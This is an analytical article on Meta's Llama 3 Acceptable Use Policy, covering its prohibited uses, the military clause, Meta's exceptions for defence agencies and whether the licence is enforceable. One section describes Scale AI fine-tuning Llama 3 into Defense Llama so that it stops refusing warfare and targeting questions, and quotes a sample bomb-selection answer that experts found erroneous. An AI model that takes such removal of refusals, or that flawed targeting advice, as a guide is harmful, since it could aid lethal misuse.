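# Meta's Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy: Prohibited Uses and the Military and Warfare Clause

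## What the policy forbids, how violations are reported, and what changed from Llama 2

The Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy lists the uses that Meta forbids for its Llama 3 language models. Meta released the models for download on 18 April 2024 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Anyone who uses them accepts the policy as part of the licence. The forbidden uses include crime, harassment, weapons and fraud, and one item bars "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications". Meta attached an almost identical list to Llama 2 in July 2023 and kept it, with some additions, for later versions up to Llama 4 in 2025.

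### Weights and the licence

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them. During training, the developer feeds text through the model, compares its guess at the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guess. Meta trained Llama 3 this way on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The weights then contain what the model has learned, so a person who has the files needs nothing further from Meta to run the model on their own machines, copy it, or change its behavior by training it further on their own examples (fine-tuning).

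An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for download, whatever conditions the licence sets. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers query the model. Llama 3 is open-weight, but it comes with conditions. In *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a page for developers, Meta answers the question of whether Llama models are open source by saying that they come under "a bespoke commercial license".

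That licence is the Meta Llama 3 Community License. It gives the licensee a free, worldwide right to use, copy, distribute and modify the models. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users at the release date need separate permission from Meta, and products built on the model must display the words "Built with Meta Llama 3". Most relevant here, section 1(b)(iv) requires licensees to obey the law and to "adhere to the Acceptable Use Policy". It also incorporates the policy by reference, which makes the policy's terms part of the licence even though they are set out in a separate document.

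A breach of the policy is therefore a breach of the licence. Under section 6, Meta may terminate the agreement if the licensee breaches "any term or condition" of it, and the licensee must then delete the models and stop using them. The section does not require Meta to give a warning or time to fix the breach. If a company used Llama 3 to write fake reviews, Meta could end its right to use the model for anything, including in parts of the business that had done nothing wrong.

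*Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, a line-by-line comparison of the two versions, quotes a sentence under which a person agrees to the licence by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the materials. The copy on Hugging Face, where many developers download models, lacks that sentence. Visitors there must log in, share their contact details and review the conditions before downloading the files, and under section 6 the agreement begins when they accept it or access the materials. None of this establishes whether a court would enforce the terms.

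A model card, the information sheet that developers publish with a model, has a weaker status than an acceptable use policy. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that model cards are not enforceable contracts and that licences do not generally refer to them, so calling a use "out of scope" in a card does not have the same force as prohibiting it. Llama 3's card puts languages other than English out of scope, but a note on the card allows developers to fine-tune the model for other languages if they comply with the licence and the policy. The policy prohibits fraud, with no similar exception.

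### The four groups of prohibited uses

The policy sorts its prohibitions into four groups.

**Breaking the law or violating others' rights.** This is the longest group. It begins with illegal activity, such as violence and terrorism, the exploitation of children, human trafficking, the illegal supply of obscene material to minors, and sexual solicitation. The last example is "any other criminal activity", so the earlier ones mostly add emphasis. A licensee may not plan, promote, encourage or contribute to such activity, so the ban covers text that urges others to commit a crime as well as the crime itself.

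Six further items follow in the same group:

- harassing, threatening or bullying people;
- discriminating in employment, credit, housing or other essential services;
- practising law, medicine, finance or another profession without the necessary licence;
- collecting or inferring sensitive personal information, such as health data, without the consents that the law requires;
- infringing the rights of third parties;
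- creating malware, or otherwise interfering with a website or computer system.

The law already forbids much of this, but the policy also lets Meta end the licence without waiting for a prosecutor or an injured party to act. Some items cover conduct that is not always a crime, such as bullying. The malware item has no exception for a security tester who writes attack code to check a client's defences with the client's consent.

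The policy forbids **activities that risk death or bodily harm**. The military clause comes first in this group, followed by guns and illegal weapons, illegal drugs and controlled substances, the operation of critical infrastructure, transport technology or heavy machinery, self-harm and harm to others, and content meant to incite violence.

The wording leaves the scope of these items unclear. The opening words forbid activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals", and then extend this to uses of the model "related to" the listed subjects. A suicide-prevention charity that uses Llama 3 to draft training material for its volunteers complies if the opening words limit the items below them, because its work reduces the risk of death. But it is in breach if the policy forbids every use related to a listed subject. The same uncertainty applies to a pharmacy that uses the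 model to track its stock of controlled painkillers.

Meta has clarified one item, the operation of critical infrastructure. In its example, an electric company that manages the grid for the city of Burlington is considering using Llama to help. The company may not, because running the grid counts as operating critical infrastructure, a term Meta applies to whatever governments consider essential to society and the economy, such as highways, bridges, tunnels and utilities. The example doesn't depend on whether the particular task could hurt anyone, which favours the broad reading, at least for infrastructure. However, the ban covers only the operation of infrastructure. A company registered under German law as an operator of critical infrastructure may still use Llama for work unrelated to operating it, so the Burlington company could presumably use the model to sort job applications.

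The prohibitions on **deceiving or misleading others** cover fraud, disinformation, defamation, spam, impersonating a person without consent, presenting the model's output as human work, and false online engagement such as fake reviews. The opening words of this group forbid the licensee to "intentionally deceive or mislead", so a violation requires intent. Meta's FAQ defines disinformation more loosely, as false or misleadingly presented information that "is intended to (or does) mislead or deceive", and "or does" would cover an honest mistake. The licence incorporates the policy but doesn't mention the FAQ, so the policy's intent requirement looks like the safer guide.

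**Failing to disclose known dangers.** The fourth group is a single line that requires licensees to "appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers of your AI system". It is aimed at people who build products. For example, a firm that offers a Llama-based health assistant, and knows from its own tests that the assistant sometimes gets doses wrong, has to tell users. The policy does not define "appropriately" or "known dangers", and it leaves open whether a line in the terms of service would be enough.

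Licensees agree not to use the model, "or allow others to use" it, in any of the ways listed in the four groups. A company that runs Llama 3 on its servers and rents out access is therefore responsible for how its customers use the model, as well as its own staff. It is unclear how much the company must do to prevent misuse by customers. The policy does not limit the duty to misuse the licensee knows about, and it prescribes no particular steps, such as screening customers or keeping logs. On a strict reading, one customer's spam campaign could put the company in breach, though "allow" could also be read to cover only misuse that the company knows about and could stop.

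The licence also requires anyone who passes on the models, or anything derived from them, to supply a copy of the agreement, and the policy goes with it. Some developers also restate the rules under their own product's name. The *Bode Acceptable Use Policy*, for a model fine-tuned from Llama 2, repeats Meta's wording with "Bode" in place of "Llama 2" and gives the fine-tuning as the reason. Downstream users who receive Llama as part of a finished product are exempt from the licence's rule about 700 million monthly users, but not from the policy.

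### Reporting a violation

The policy ends with a request to report violations, software bugs and "other problems that could lead to a violation". It is only a request, and the policy puts no duty to report on licensees or anyone else. Meta provided four channels when it shipped Llama 3:

- a page on GitHub, the code-hosting site, for issues with the model itself;
- a web form for risky content that the model has generated;
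- Meta's page for bugs and security concerns;
- an email address, LlamaUseReport@meta.com, for violations of the policy and unlicensed uses of the model.

The email address is the only channel meant for reporting misuse by people. For example, someone would send an email about a company selling a Llama-based tool for writing fake reviews, but would use the web form if the model gave them instructions for a weapon.

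Such reports matter more for an open-weight model than for one that runs on its maker's servers. Meta states that once a developer has downloaded a Llama model, Meta cannot see the model's inputs or outputs unless someone sends them to Meta or publishes them.

The policy does not explain what happens to a report. It does not identify who at Meta reads the emails or who decides whether a use is a breach. It sets no deadline for a reply, gives the accused licensee no right to respond or appeal, and does not commit Meta to publishing results. The licence fills none of these gaps, because section 6 gives Meta the power to terminate but sets out no procedure for using it. Meta's FAQ covers the policy in some detail but gives no figures on how many reports Meta has received or how many licences it has ended. An outsider who sends a report cannot tell from these documents whether anyone will act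 on it.

### From Llama 2 to Llama 4

The policy in Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* lists the same prohibited uses as the Llama 3 policy, in the same four groups, in the same order and in almost exactly the same words. For Llama 3, Meta changed the name of the model, the web address of the policy and the GitHub address for reporting issues. The Llama 2 policy already contained the military clause, word for word, and the other three reporting channels.

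| Version | Release | Prohibited uses, compared with the previous version | GitHub repository for model issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Four groups | llama |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | Same list, new model name | llama3 |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Same list, new model name | llama-models |
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | Adds a ban on circumventing safety measures, two weapons statutes and a fifth group on third-party tools; rewords the privacy item; excludes EU licensees from multimodal models | llama-models |
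| Llama 4 | 2025 | Same list as Llama 3.2, new model name | llama-models |

Two things may explain the mistake. The name "Llama 3" also covers 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, and the list of prohibited uses grew within that family, five months after the first release. Meta also changed the licence in April 2024, adding the "Built with Meta Llama 3" notice and a rule that models made with Llama 3 must carry its name, but neither addition concerns prohibited uses.

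Meta did not change the list of prohibited uses for Llama 3.1 either. In the copy Meta put on Hugging Face, the line with the reporting email address still refers to unlicensed uses of "Meta Llama 3", apparently a leftover from the earlier text. The substantive change in July 2024 was again to the licence, which Meta loosened. Llama 2 and Llama 3 licensees could not use the models or their output to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped that ban from Llama 3.1 onwards, but anyone who distributes a model improved this way must begin its name with "Llama".

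Meta's *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which accompanied a licence dated 25 September 2024, made the substantive additions. The most consequential is a new item in the first group that forbids licensees to deliberately bypass or remove the model's safety measures, to help anyone else do so, or to enable functions that Meta has disabled. Previously, fine-tuning Llama 3 until it stopped refusing dangerous requests did not by itself violate any item on the list, because the licence expressly allows modification. Only a later harmful use, by the licensee or by someone the licensee allowed to use the model, would have been a breach.

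Meta also extended the military clause to materials and activities under two US statutes, one on biological weapons and one on chemical weapons. This probably forbade little new, since the list already ruled out all criminal activity. A fifth group bars licensees from using the model with third-party tools "designed to generate unlawful content or engage in unlawful or harmful conduct", and from presenting the output of such tools as connected with Meta or Llama. Meta also changed the item on personal data, which now mentions information about a person's identity. Meta doesn't explain this change in the policy, but it may have been made because Llama 3.2 included models that take images as well as text, which make it easier to identify strangers from photographs.

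The last addition restricts who may use the model rather than what they may use it for. Meta does not license its multimodal models, which handle more than text, to individuals who live in the European Union or companies whose principal place of business is there. People in the EU may still use a finished product that contains such a model. According to the FAQ, an EU resident who works for a non-EU company may use the multimodal models at work, but not for private projects at home. The FAQ also says that a non-EU company may have developers in its EU office work with the models and may sell the resulting product in the EU, but its EU-based affiliates may not take part in developing or distributing it.

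Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) repeats the Llama 3.2 list with the name changed, and keeps the exclusion.

These comparisons are best checked against the copies Meta shipped with the models, because Meta has since edited its web pages. The web version of Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* has the same prohibitions as the original, but its GitHub link now leads to the newer llama-models repository, and the policy itself has moved to a new address. In the web version of Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, a lettering error makes human trafficking a separate item, which raises the count of lettered items by one. These edits are harmless, but they show that the online text can change after people have downloaded the model. The licence incorporates the policy by citing a web address, and it does not settle whether a later edit would bind someone who accepted the earlier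 wording.

Meta's 2026 Muse models come under other terms. Muse Glimmer uses the standard open-source Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Muse Spark Open uses a new Muse Model License, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The Model API terms, which have their own acceptable use policy, cover models that customers reach through Meta's servers. ConductAtlas keeps a copy of the Model API terms.

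## What the military clause covers, and the exceptions Meta made

The military clause, item 2(a) of the policy, covers "military", "warfare", "nuclear industries or applications", "espionage", and use for materials or activities subject to ITAR, the US rules on arms exports. Neither the policy nor the licence defines any of these terms. Meta's FAQ explains "disinformation" and "critical infrastructure" but nothing in item 2(a), so licensees have to rely on the terms' ordinary meanings.

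### The five parts

"Military" ordinarily refers to armed forces and work done for them. The clause does not distinguish combat units from the rest, so the word applies to a naval academy or a defence ministry's payroll office as much as to an artillery regiment. "Warfare" adds fighting by anyone, so the clause also covers a militia that belongs to no state's armed forces.

"Nuclear industries or applications" covers much more than weapons. Nuclear power stations, fuel plants and firms that handle radioactive waste all belong to the nuclear industry, and a hospital's use of radioactive tracers might count as a nuclear application. "Espionage" means secretly gathering information that its holder wants to protect. The clause makes no exception for a government's own intelligence service, and the word also covers a company spying on a competitor.

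The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are the State Department's rules for exporting defence articles, such as missiles and combat aircraft, and related technical data, such as drawings and repair instructions. This part of the clause applies to the material, regardless of who uses it. For example, a civilian machine shop that makes one bracket for a missile handles ITAR data. The shop could hold every export permit it needs and still breach the policy by asking Llama 3 to summarise the bracket's drawing, because the clause covers anything "subject to" the rules, including material handled lawfully.

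Item 2(b) separately bans "guns and illegal weapons (including weapon development)". The word "guns" has no qualifier, so 2(b) covers even a lawful maker of hunting rifles with no link to an army. A firm that builds guided missiles for an air force falls under 2(a) but probably not 2(b), since its weapons are legal and not guns. A firm that designs army rifles falls under both. If Meta gave that firm permission for military use, it would be unclear whether the permission also lifted the ban on guns.

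### How the wording changed

Meta restricted military use of a language model before it released Llama. In 2022 it released the language model OPT-175B to researchers. Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited use for "military purposes or in the service of nuclear technology". It also prohibited surveillance, including research on surveillance, and biometric processing, which is the handling of data about bodily features such as faces and fingerprints. The same bans applied to any data the model produced.

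Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, for the first LLaMA model in 2023, repeated these restrictions. It added an export clause that named nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missile technology.

Both licences banned military use, whether or not a particular use could hurt anyone. Meta addressed danger in a separate disclaimer, which said that people who used the model where a failure could cause serious injury did so at their own risk. A civilian researcher could accept that risk, but an army researcher could not use the model for even a harmless military project.

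Meta rewrote the ban for Llama 2, when it opened the models to commercial use. It added warfare, espionage and anything subject to ITAR, and widened "nuclear technology" to "nuclear industries or applications". It also moved the ban under a heading about activities that risk death or bodily harm, which is why the ban's scope is now uncertain.

Meta removed the express bans on surveillance and biometric processing in the same rewrite. The closest replacement is the item on sensitive personal information, which does not prohibit lawful collection. A police force that used the model to read a suspect's messages under a warrant would have breached the first LLaMA licence, but it probably would not breach the Llama 3 policy.

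Llama 3 kept the Llama 2 wording. With Llama 3.2, Meta added references to the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 and the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997 to the clause. This brought back biological and chemical weapons, which the first LLaMA licence had named. The Llama 3 clause was still on Meta's website, unchanged, in August 2026. Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence has no list of prohibited uses, so an army may run that model without asking Meta.

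### All military use, or only dangerous use?

The scope of the military clause is also unclear, because the heading refers to a "risk of death or bodily harm" without specifying how that risk relates to the subjects listed under it. Read broadly, the clause forbids every use related to a listed field, even a safe one, while a narrow reading forbids only uses that contribute to a risk of death or injury. The table applies both readings to some ordinary cases. The results are interpretations of the text, and Meta has not published a ruling on any of them.

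| Use of Llama 3 | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising maintenance manuals for military aircraft | Forbidden | Unclear |
| Scheduling nurses at an army hospital | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Drafting job adverts for a civil nuclear plant | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Helping to run the plant's reactor | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Advising on which bomb to use against a target | Forbidden | Forbidden |

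The maintenance manuals are the hardest case. Summarising one is harmless in itself, but a wrong figure in the summary could cause an aircraft to crash, and a correct summary helps return a bomber to service. The heading covers anyone who "facilitates" a dangerous activity, so even the narrow reading may include work that supports fighting only indirectly. The limit is hard to define, since an army hospital also returns soldiers to combat. The manuals may also be ITAR technical data, in which case another part of the clause applies.

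The Burlington example from Meta's FAQ somewhat supports the broad reading, but the infrastructure item covers only the "operation" of infrastructure, and item 2(a) has no such limit. An ordinary electric company can use Llama 3 for its job adverts, but a nuclear electric company has no comparable assurance because its whole business is a "nuclear industry".

Taken literally, however, the broad reading would ban uses that Meta is very unlikely to have intended to ban. A historian could not use Llama 3 to summarise letters from the Napoleonic Wars, because that use is "related to" warfare. The clause most likely forbids work for armed forces or the nuclear industry but allows discussion of those subjects. A careful company with an army as its customer would assume that it needed permission even for routine tasks such as preparing a staff rota.

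### The exception of November 2024

Meta announced such permission on 4 November 2024. Nick Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was making Llama available to US government agencies, "including those that are working on defense and national security applications", and to private companies that support them. Mark Zuckerberg had told investors the week before that Meta was working with the public sector to spread Llama across the US government, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*.

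Clegg did not name any defence or intelligence agency that would use the models. He did name fourteen companies. Six sell cloud services or business software (Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, IBM, Snowflake and Databricks), three are consultancies (Deloitte, Booz Allen and Accenture Federal Services), and the other five are Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril, Leidos and Scale AI, which all do defence work. Some of the fourteen, such as Amazon and Microsoft, host the models on secure servers for government customers. Others were building tools:

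- Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents, so that technicians could find faults faster.
- Lockheed Martin was using it to write code, analyse data and improve business processes.
- Scale AI was fine-tuning it for planning operations and "identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

A Meta representative told Mobile World Live that the company was also making the models available to agencies and contractors in the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These countries and the United States form the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance.

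Clegg's post does not mention the Acceptable Use Policy. Meta left the military clause in place for existing versions of Llama and included it in the Llama 4 policy in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) reported that Meta had "granted approval" for uses that the policy forbids. This is more accurate than The Intercept's (2024) statement that a provision in Llama's terms "previously prohibited military uses", which implies that Meta had deleted it.

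The permission is therefore not in the text itself. According to Meta's FAQ, a researcher, government agency, government partner "or other entity" with a prohibited use in mind can email Meta a detailed request, which Meta will consider "on a case-by-case basis". A nuclear plant or a hospital can apply in the same way as an army. The FAQ gives no criteria or deadline for a decision, and Meta does not publish a list of the exceptions it has granted. The licence has a procedure for companies with more than 700 million users to request permission, but none for prohibited uses.

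This leaves the scope of the exception unclear. A small software firm that Clegg did not name, subcontracting on a US Army project, might count as one of the "private sector partners", or it might have to write to Meta first. Clegg asked governments to use AI responsibly and in line with international law, but he did not otherwise say which military uses remained prohibited.

### Defense Llama

The best-documented product of the exception is Defense Llama, which Scale AI announced on the same day. Scale AI began by supplying labelled training data and also sells AI systems to the US military. Its *Defense Llama* (2024) describes a version of Llama 3 for "planning military or intelligence operations and understanding adversary vulnerabilities", available only in controlled US government environments.

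Scale AI made Defense Llama because developers train commercial models to refuse questions about warfare, as Dan Tadross, the company's head of federal delivery, explained in DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024). This makes sense for the public, but an officer using such a model in a planning exercise might be told to seek a diplomatic solution. To reduce these refusals, Scale AI fine-tuned Llama 3 on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy. It then used human feedback to adjust the model's tone, with examples based on the intelligence agencies' style guides.

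The Llama 3 policy did not forbid this kind of retraining in itself. Since Llama 3.2, Meta's list of prohibited uses has also included removing safety measures, so a similar product built on a later version would seem to need permission under both that item and the military clause.

The timing suggests Scale AI had permission before the public did. DefenseScoop reported that the company had worked on the model "over the last year" and that users in combatant commands, the US military's main operational headquarters, already had access on some networks. Scale AI described the model as a collaboration with Meta and quoted Meta's chief strategy officer in its announcement. Meta evidently knew about the work, though neither company has published the terms.

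There is little public evidence of how well Defense Llama works. Tadross showed it to DefenseScoop alongside another commercial model. When asked which munition would destroy a hardened structure with the least damage to a nearby civilian building, Defense Llama gave a long answer that listed factors such as the distance to civilian facilities, while the other model declined to answer. Defense Llama also answered a question about Iran's tactics against coalition forces, and the other model again declined. The demonstration showed that fine-tuning had reduced refusals, but two questions chosen by the company cannot show that the answers were reliable.

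The Intercept asked weapons experts to judge a sample answer from Scale AI's website. In the sample, a user asks which guided bombs an F-35B fighter could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while limiting collateral damage, and the answer recommends three, weighing from 500 to 2,000 pounds. Trevor Ball, a former US Army bomb disposal technician, found technical errors, including a reference to a 500-pound penetrating bomb that the United States does not have. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said the answer "completely fails" to match the weapon to the goal of sparing civilians. The experts also faulted the question, because choosing a suitable weapon requires knowing what the building is and where it stands.

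Scale AI replied that the image was only meant to show that a customised model can respond to military questions, and said that treating it as real output was "ridiculous". It later added the caption "for demo purposes only". The reply is partly fair, because the experts never had access to the model. But Scale AI had chosen the example to advertise the product, and it did not answer when The Intercept asked whether military customers were using the model in this way. On a later product page, *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, Scale AI still offers models built on Llama 3 and lists "target analysis" among their uses.

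### Later extensions

In September 2025 Meta extended the exception to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union, and confirmed access for the Five Eyes countries. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the change in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) and wrote that Meta might add further countries "in consultation with the US government". Euronews (2025) noted that Meta's terms still barred military use.

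Kaplan's list does not include Poland, which belongs to NATO, and access for NATO as an organisation does not obviously extend to the Polish army. Meta's policy also withholds its multimodal models from companies based in the EU, and Kaplan did not explain whether a French or German defence contractor is now also exempt from that restriction.

*How Meta Is Supporting US National Security With AI* (Meta, 2025) lists US military uses of the models. US Special Operations Command adopted SOFChat, a Llama-based system from the start-up Legion Intelligence. Meta credits it with producing intelligence reports 18 times faster and processing video nine times faster, but does not explain how anyone measured this. EdgeRunner AI built a model that runs on a laptop without an internet connection, for tasks such as translation, finding safe places to land an aircraft and working out how much food and water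 a unit needs. Lockheed Martin's engineers used Llama to learn how a government flight simulator works. Some of these uses would have needed permission on either reading of the clause.

The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for US federal agencies, added Llama to its OneGov programme on 22 September 2025. Agencies could already download the models free of charge, so the arrangement includes no discount. GSA (2025) said its role was to verify that Llama met federal requirements, so that agencies do not each have to negotiate separately. The announcement covers all federal departments but does not mention the military clause.

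Meta's role in defence was less visible in 2026. The Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks, and The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Meta is not on the list, although Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle had been its partners in supplying Llama to the government. Meta also has an indirect stake in defence work through Scale AI. It bought 49% of the company in June 2025, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reported a contract five times the size of the one Scale AI had won the previous September. How much of that work uses Llama is not public.

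### The arguments over the exception

Meta's first argument, as Clegg wrote, is that language models can support the security of the United States and its allies by helping them plan logistics, track terrorist financing and strengthen cyber defences. Kaplan added that open weights suit this work particularly well, because an agency can run the model on its own classified machines without sending sensitive data to an outside company. But any other army can download the model and get the same advantage. Three days before Clegg's post, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with military links had built a tool called ChatBIT on a Llama model.

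Clegg answered that open models will spread whatever the United States does. He expected one global standard to emerge, as happened with the operating systems Linux and Android, and argued that it should be American rather than Chinese. According to CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded to the Reuters report by calling for a bill that could have stopped American developers from releasing weights at all. Meta had an obvious interest in showing lawmakers that open weights also served the US military. Fortune (2024) read Clegg's post mainly as an attempt to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the right one.

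Zena Assaad, an engineering lecturer at the Australian National University, argued in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* (2024) that the decision "appears to contravene" Meta's own policy. Strictly speaking, it does not, because the policy binds licensees and Meta may permit uses that the policy forbids. Assaad's more serious concern was that people who use Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp may be contributing to military programmes without knowing it, because AI companies often train their models on what users type.

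The Llama 3 model card states that neither the pretraining data nor the fine-tuning data includes Meta user data. This gives Meta a good reply to concerns about the use of such data in Llama 3, and so in Defense Llama, but not in Llama 4. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes Meta as saying that Llama 4's training data includes public posts from Facebook and Instagram and people's conversations with Meta AI. Someone who posted publicly on Instagram may therefore have helped to train a model that Meta now offers to the armed forces of several countries. Meta does not discuss this in its announcements of the exception.

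Meta can also be accused of applying the clause selectively, since the exception allows some armies to do what others may not. Meta's defence is that it openly favours the United States and democratic allies, and expects them to follow international law and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of principles that the United States and many of its allies have endorsed. Although a company may reasonably prefer some customers to others, the clause's heading concerns the risk of death or bodily harm, which does not depend on an army's nationality. As the text stands, a US officer may use Llama 3 to plan an attack, but a Swiss army hospital should probably ask Meta before using it to schedule nurses' shifts.

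## Whether the restrictions bind in law

A Swiss army hospital that used Llama 3 without asking would face legal consequences only if Meta could enforce the policy. Meta would have to show either that it owns a right in the weights or that the hospital made a contract with it. A contract claim would also have to survive a defence based on federal copyright law, and a court would have to be able to grant a useful remedy. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley find weaknesses at each of these points. Their article covers US law, which is relevant because Meta's licence specifies California law.

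### Copyright in the weights

Copyright would be Meta's strongest ground, because it binds even people who never agreed to the licence. Copying a protected work without permission is infringement, and the licence grants that permission. Anyone who wanted the model would have to accept Meta's conditions, which is how open-source software licences work.

Meta can license only what it owns. Section 1(a) of the licence grants permission under whatever rights are "owned by Meta" in the materials, but does not list those rights.

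Henderson and Lemley think that model weights probably have no copyright, for two reasons. First, US copyright requires a human author. In 2023 the Copyright Office compared prompting an AI system to giving "instructions to a commissioned artist", because the person describes the result and the machine determines how to produce it. Training is similar in that Meta's engineers chose the data and the method, but an algorithm set each of the billions of weights. Second, copyright does not cover a procedure, process or method of operation, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning input into output.

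The best argument that copyright protects Llama 3's weights is an analogy to ordinary software. A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Hardly anyone can read object code, but a federal appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) that copying it is infringement. The weights are also an unreadable file, and anyone who downloads Llama 3 copies all of it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a person wrote, whereas the weights have no human-written original.

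Meta could also cite an 1884 Supreme Court decision that upheld copyright in a portrait photograph because the photographer had chosen the pose, costume and light, even though the camera made the image. Meta's engineers made choices too, but gathering training text gives them much less control over any particular weight than a photographer has over a portrait. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also considers copyright in weights unlikely, but notes that there is no settled precedent.

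Meta probably owns copyright in the software it supplies for running the model, but users can run the model without it. The Hugging Face page for Llama 3 gives instructions for several other programs, such as vLLM. Meta might argue that the weights contain copies of protected text. Courts disagree about whether weights can contain such copies. The Decoder reported that a Munich court had accepted the idea and the High Court in London had rejected it. But most of that text belongs to other people, and the argument would help authors who are suing AI companies over training data.

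Even if a court found copyright in the weights, Meta could use a copyright suit to enforce only those licence terms that are tied to the copyright itself, such as a limit on copying. It could enforce other terms only under contract law. The military clause restricts the purpose for which people use the model, so it may well be enforceable only in contract. Meta could perhaps avoid this difficulty by terminating the licence first, since any copying after that would be unlicensed.

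### Clicking, using and copying

A contract claim does not depend on copyright, but Meta can bring one only against people who agreed to the terms. Anyone who downloads Llama 3 from an official repository must first accept them. US courts require little more than that to find a contract, even though the user could not negotiate the terms and probably did not read them.

*Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* quotes a licence term that counts use or distribution as agreement. This is a much weaker basis for binding someone to the licence than a click to accept it. Courts may accept use as agreement when the user had reasonable notice of the terms, but Chae and colleagues point out that US courts are sceptical of terms behind a link. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, refused to hold a customer to terms linked at the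 foot of the retailer's web pages. The rule that use counts as agreement is itself part of the licence, so it can hardly bind someone who has never seen the licence.

When a licensee passes on copies of Llama 3 through a mirror site, displaying the agreement prominently may give visitors enough notice to be bound by it. But Henderson and Lemley found that people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. If the agreement is missing, Meta could sue the uploader for leaving it out, but a person who downloads that copy has not agreed to Meta's terms.

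Meta has lost a case on a similar point. It sued Bright Data, a company that collects data from websites, for breaking the terms of Facebook and Instagram. In January 2024 a federal court in California rejected the claim because Bright Data could reach the public pages without logging in to an account subject to those terms.

A contract also normally requires each side to give something. Meta gives the files to people who download them directly from Meta. People who download a copy from a mirror site get only permission from Meta, which they do not need if copyright does not protect the weights.

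### Why courts divide on pre-emption

A company that clicked "I Accept" could still argue that federal copyright law pre-empts a contract claim against it, since contract claims arise under state law. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) explains that section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces a state-law claim if the work is of a kind that copyright covers and the right claimed is equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as reproduction.

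Copyright law can preempt a contract even if the work is not copyrighted. Congress left facts and ideas free for anyone to copy, and preemption would achieve little if a company could restrict copying them by contract. Meta could therefore lose on both copyright and contract, because the weights might be too mechanical for copyright but still fall within the area that copyright law reserves. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no court had decided whether machine-made material falls within that area.

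Courts mainly disagree about when a contract right is equivalent to copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit appeals court held that rights under a simple contract are not equivalent, because copyright restricts everyone and a contract restricts only its parties. On this view, the agreement itself is an "extra element" that almost always lets the claim survive. Several other appeals courts follow *ProCD*.

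The Second Circuit in New York and the Sixth Circuit in Ohio look instead at what the contract forbids, which the law firm Perkins Coie describes as the minority approach. The Second Circuit applied it in 2022, when the lyrics site Genius sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that a promise not to copy them protected the same rights as copyright.

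The military clause should be easier to enforce than Genius's terms under either approach, since it concerns what people do with the model and has little to do with copying. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be more receptive to terms that protect public safety than to terms that block competitors. The ban on using the model's output to improve other language models is therefore probably the part of the Llama 3 licence most open to legal challenge.

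The doctrine also has a broader version, conflict pre-emption. The legal scholar Guy Rub explains in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, on Eric Goldman's blog, that it bars state law, including contract law, from undercutting federal policy. Judge William Alsup of the federal court for northern California used this reasoning in May 2024 to reject claims by X, formerly Twitter, against Bright Data. X did not own its users' posts, and Alsup objected that X's standard terms would create a private copyright system.

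Meta's licence is also a standard form offered to everyone. But Alsup accepted that laws serving other interests, such as privacy, could survive preemption, and preventing deaths seems to be such an interest. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024) adds that X might have won if it had owned the posts, though that would help Meta little if nobody owns the weights.

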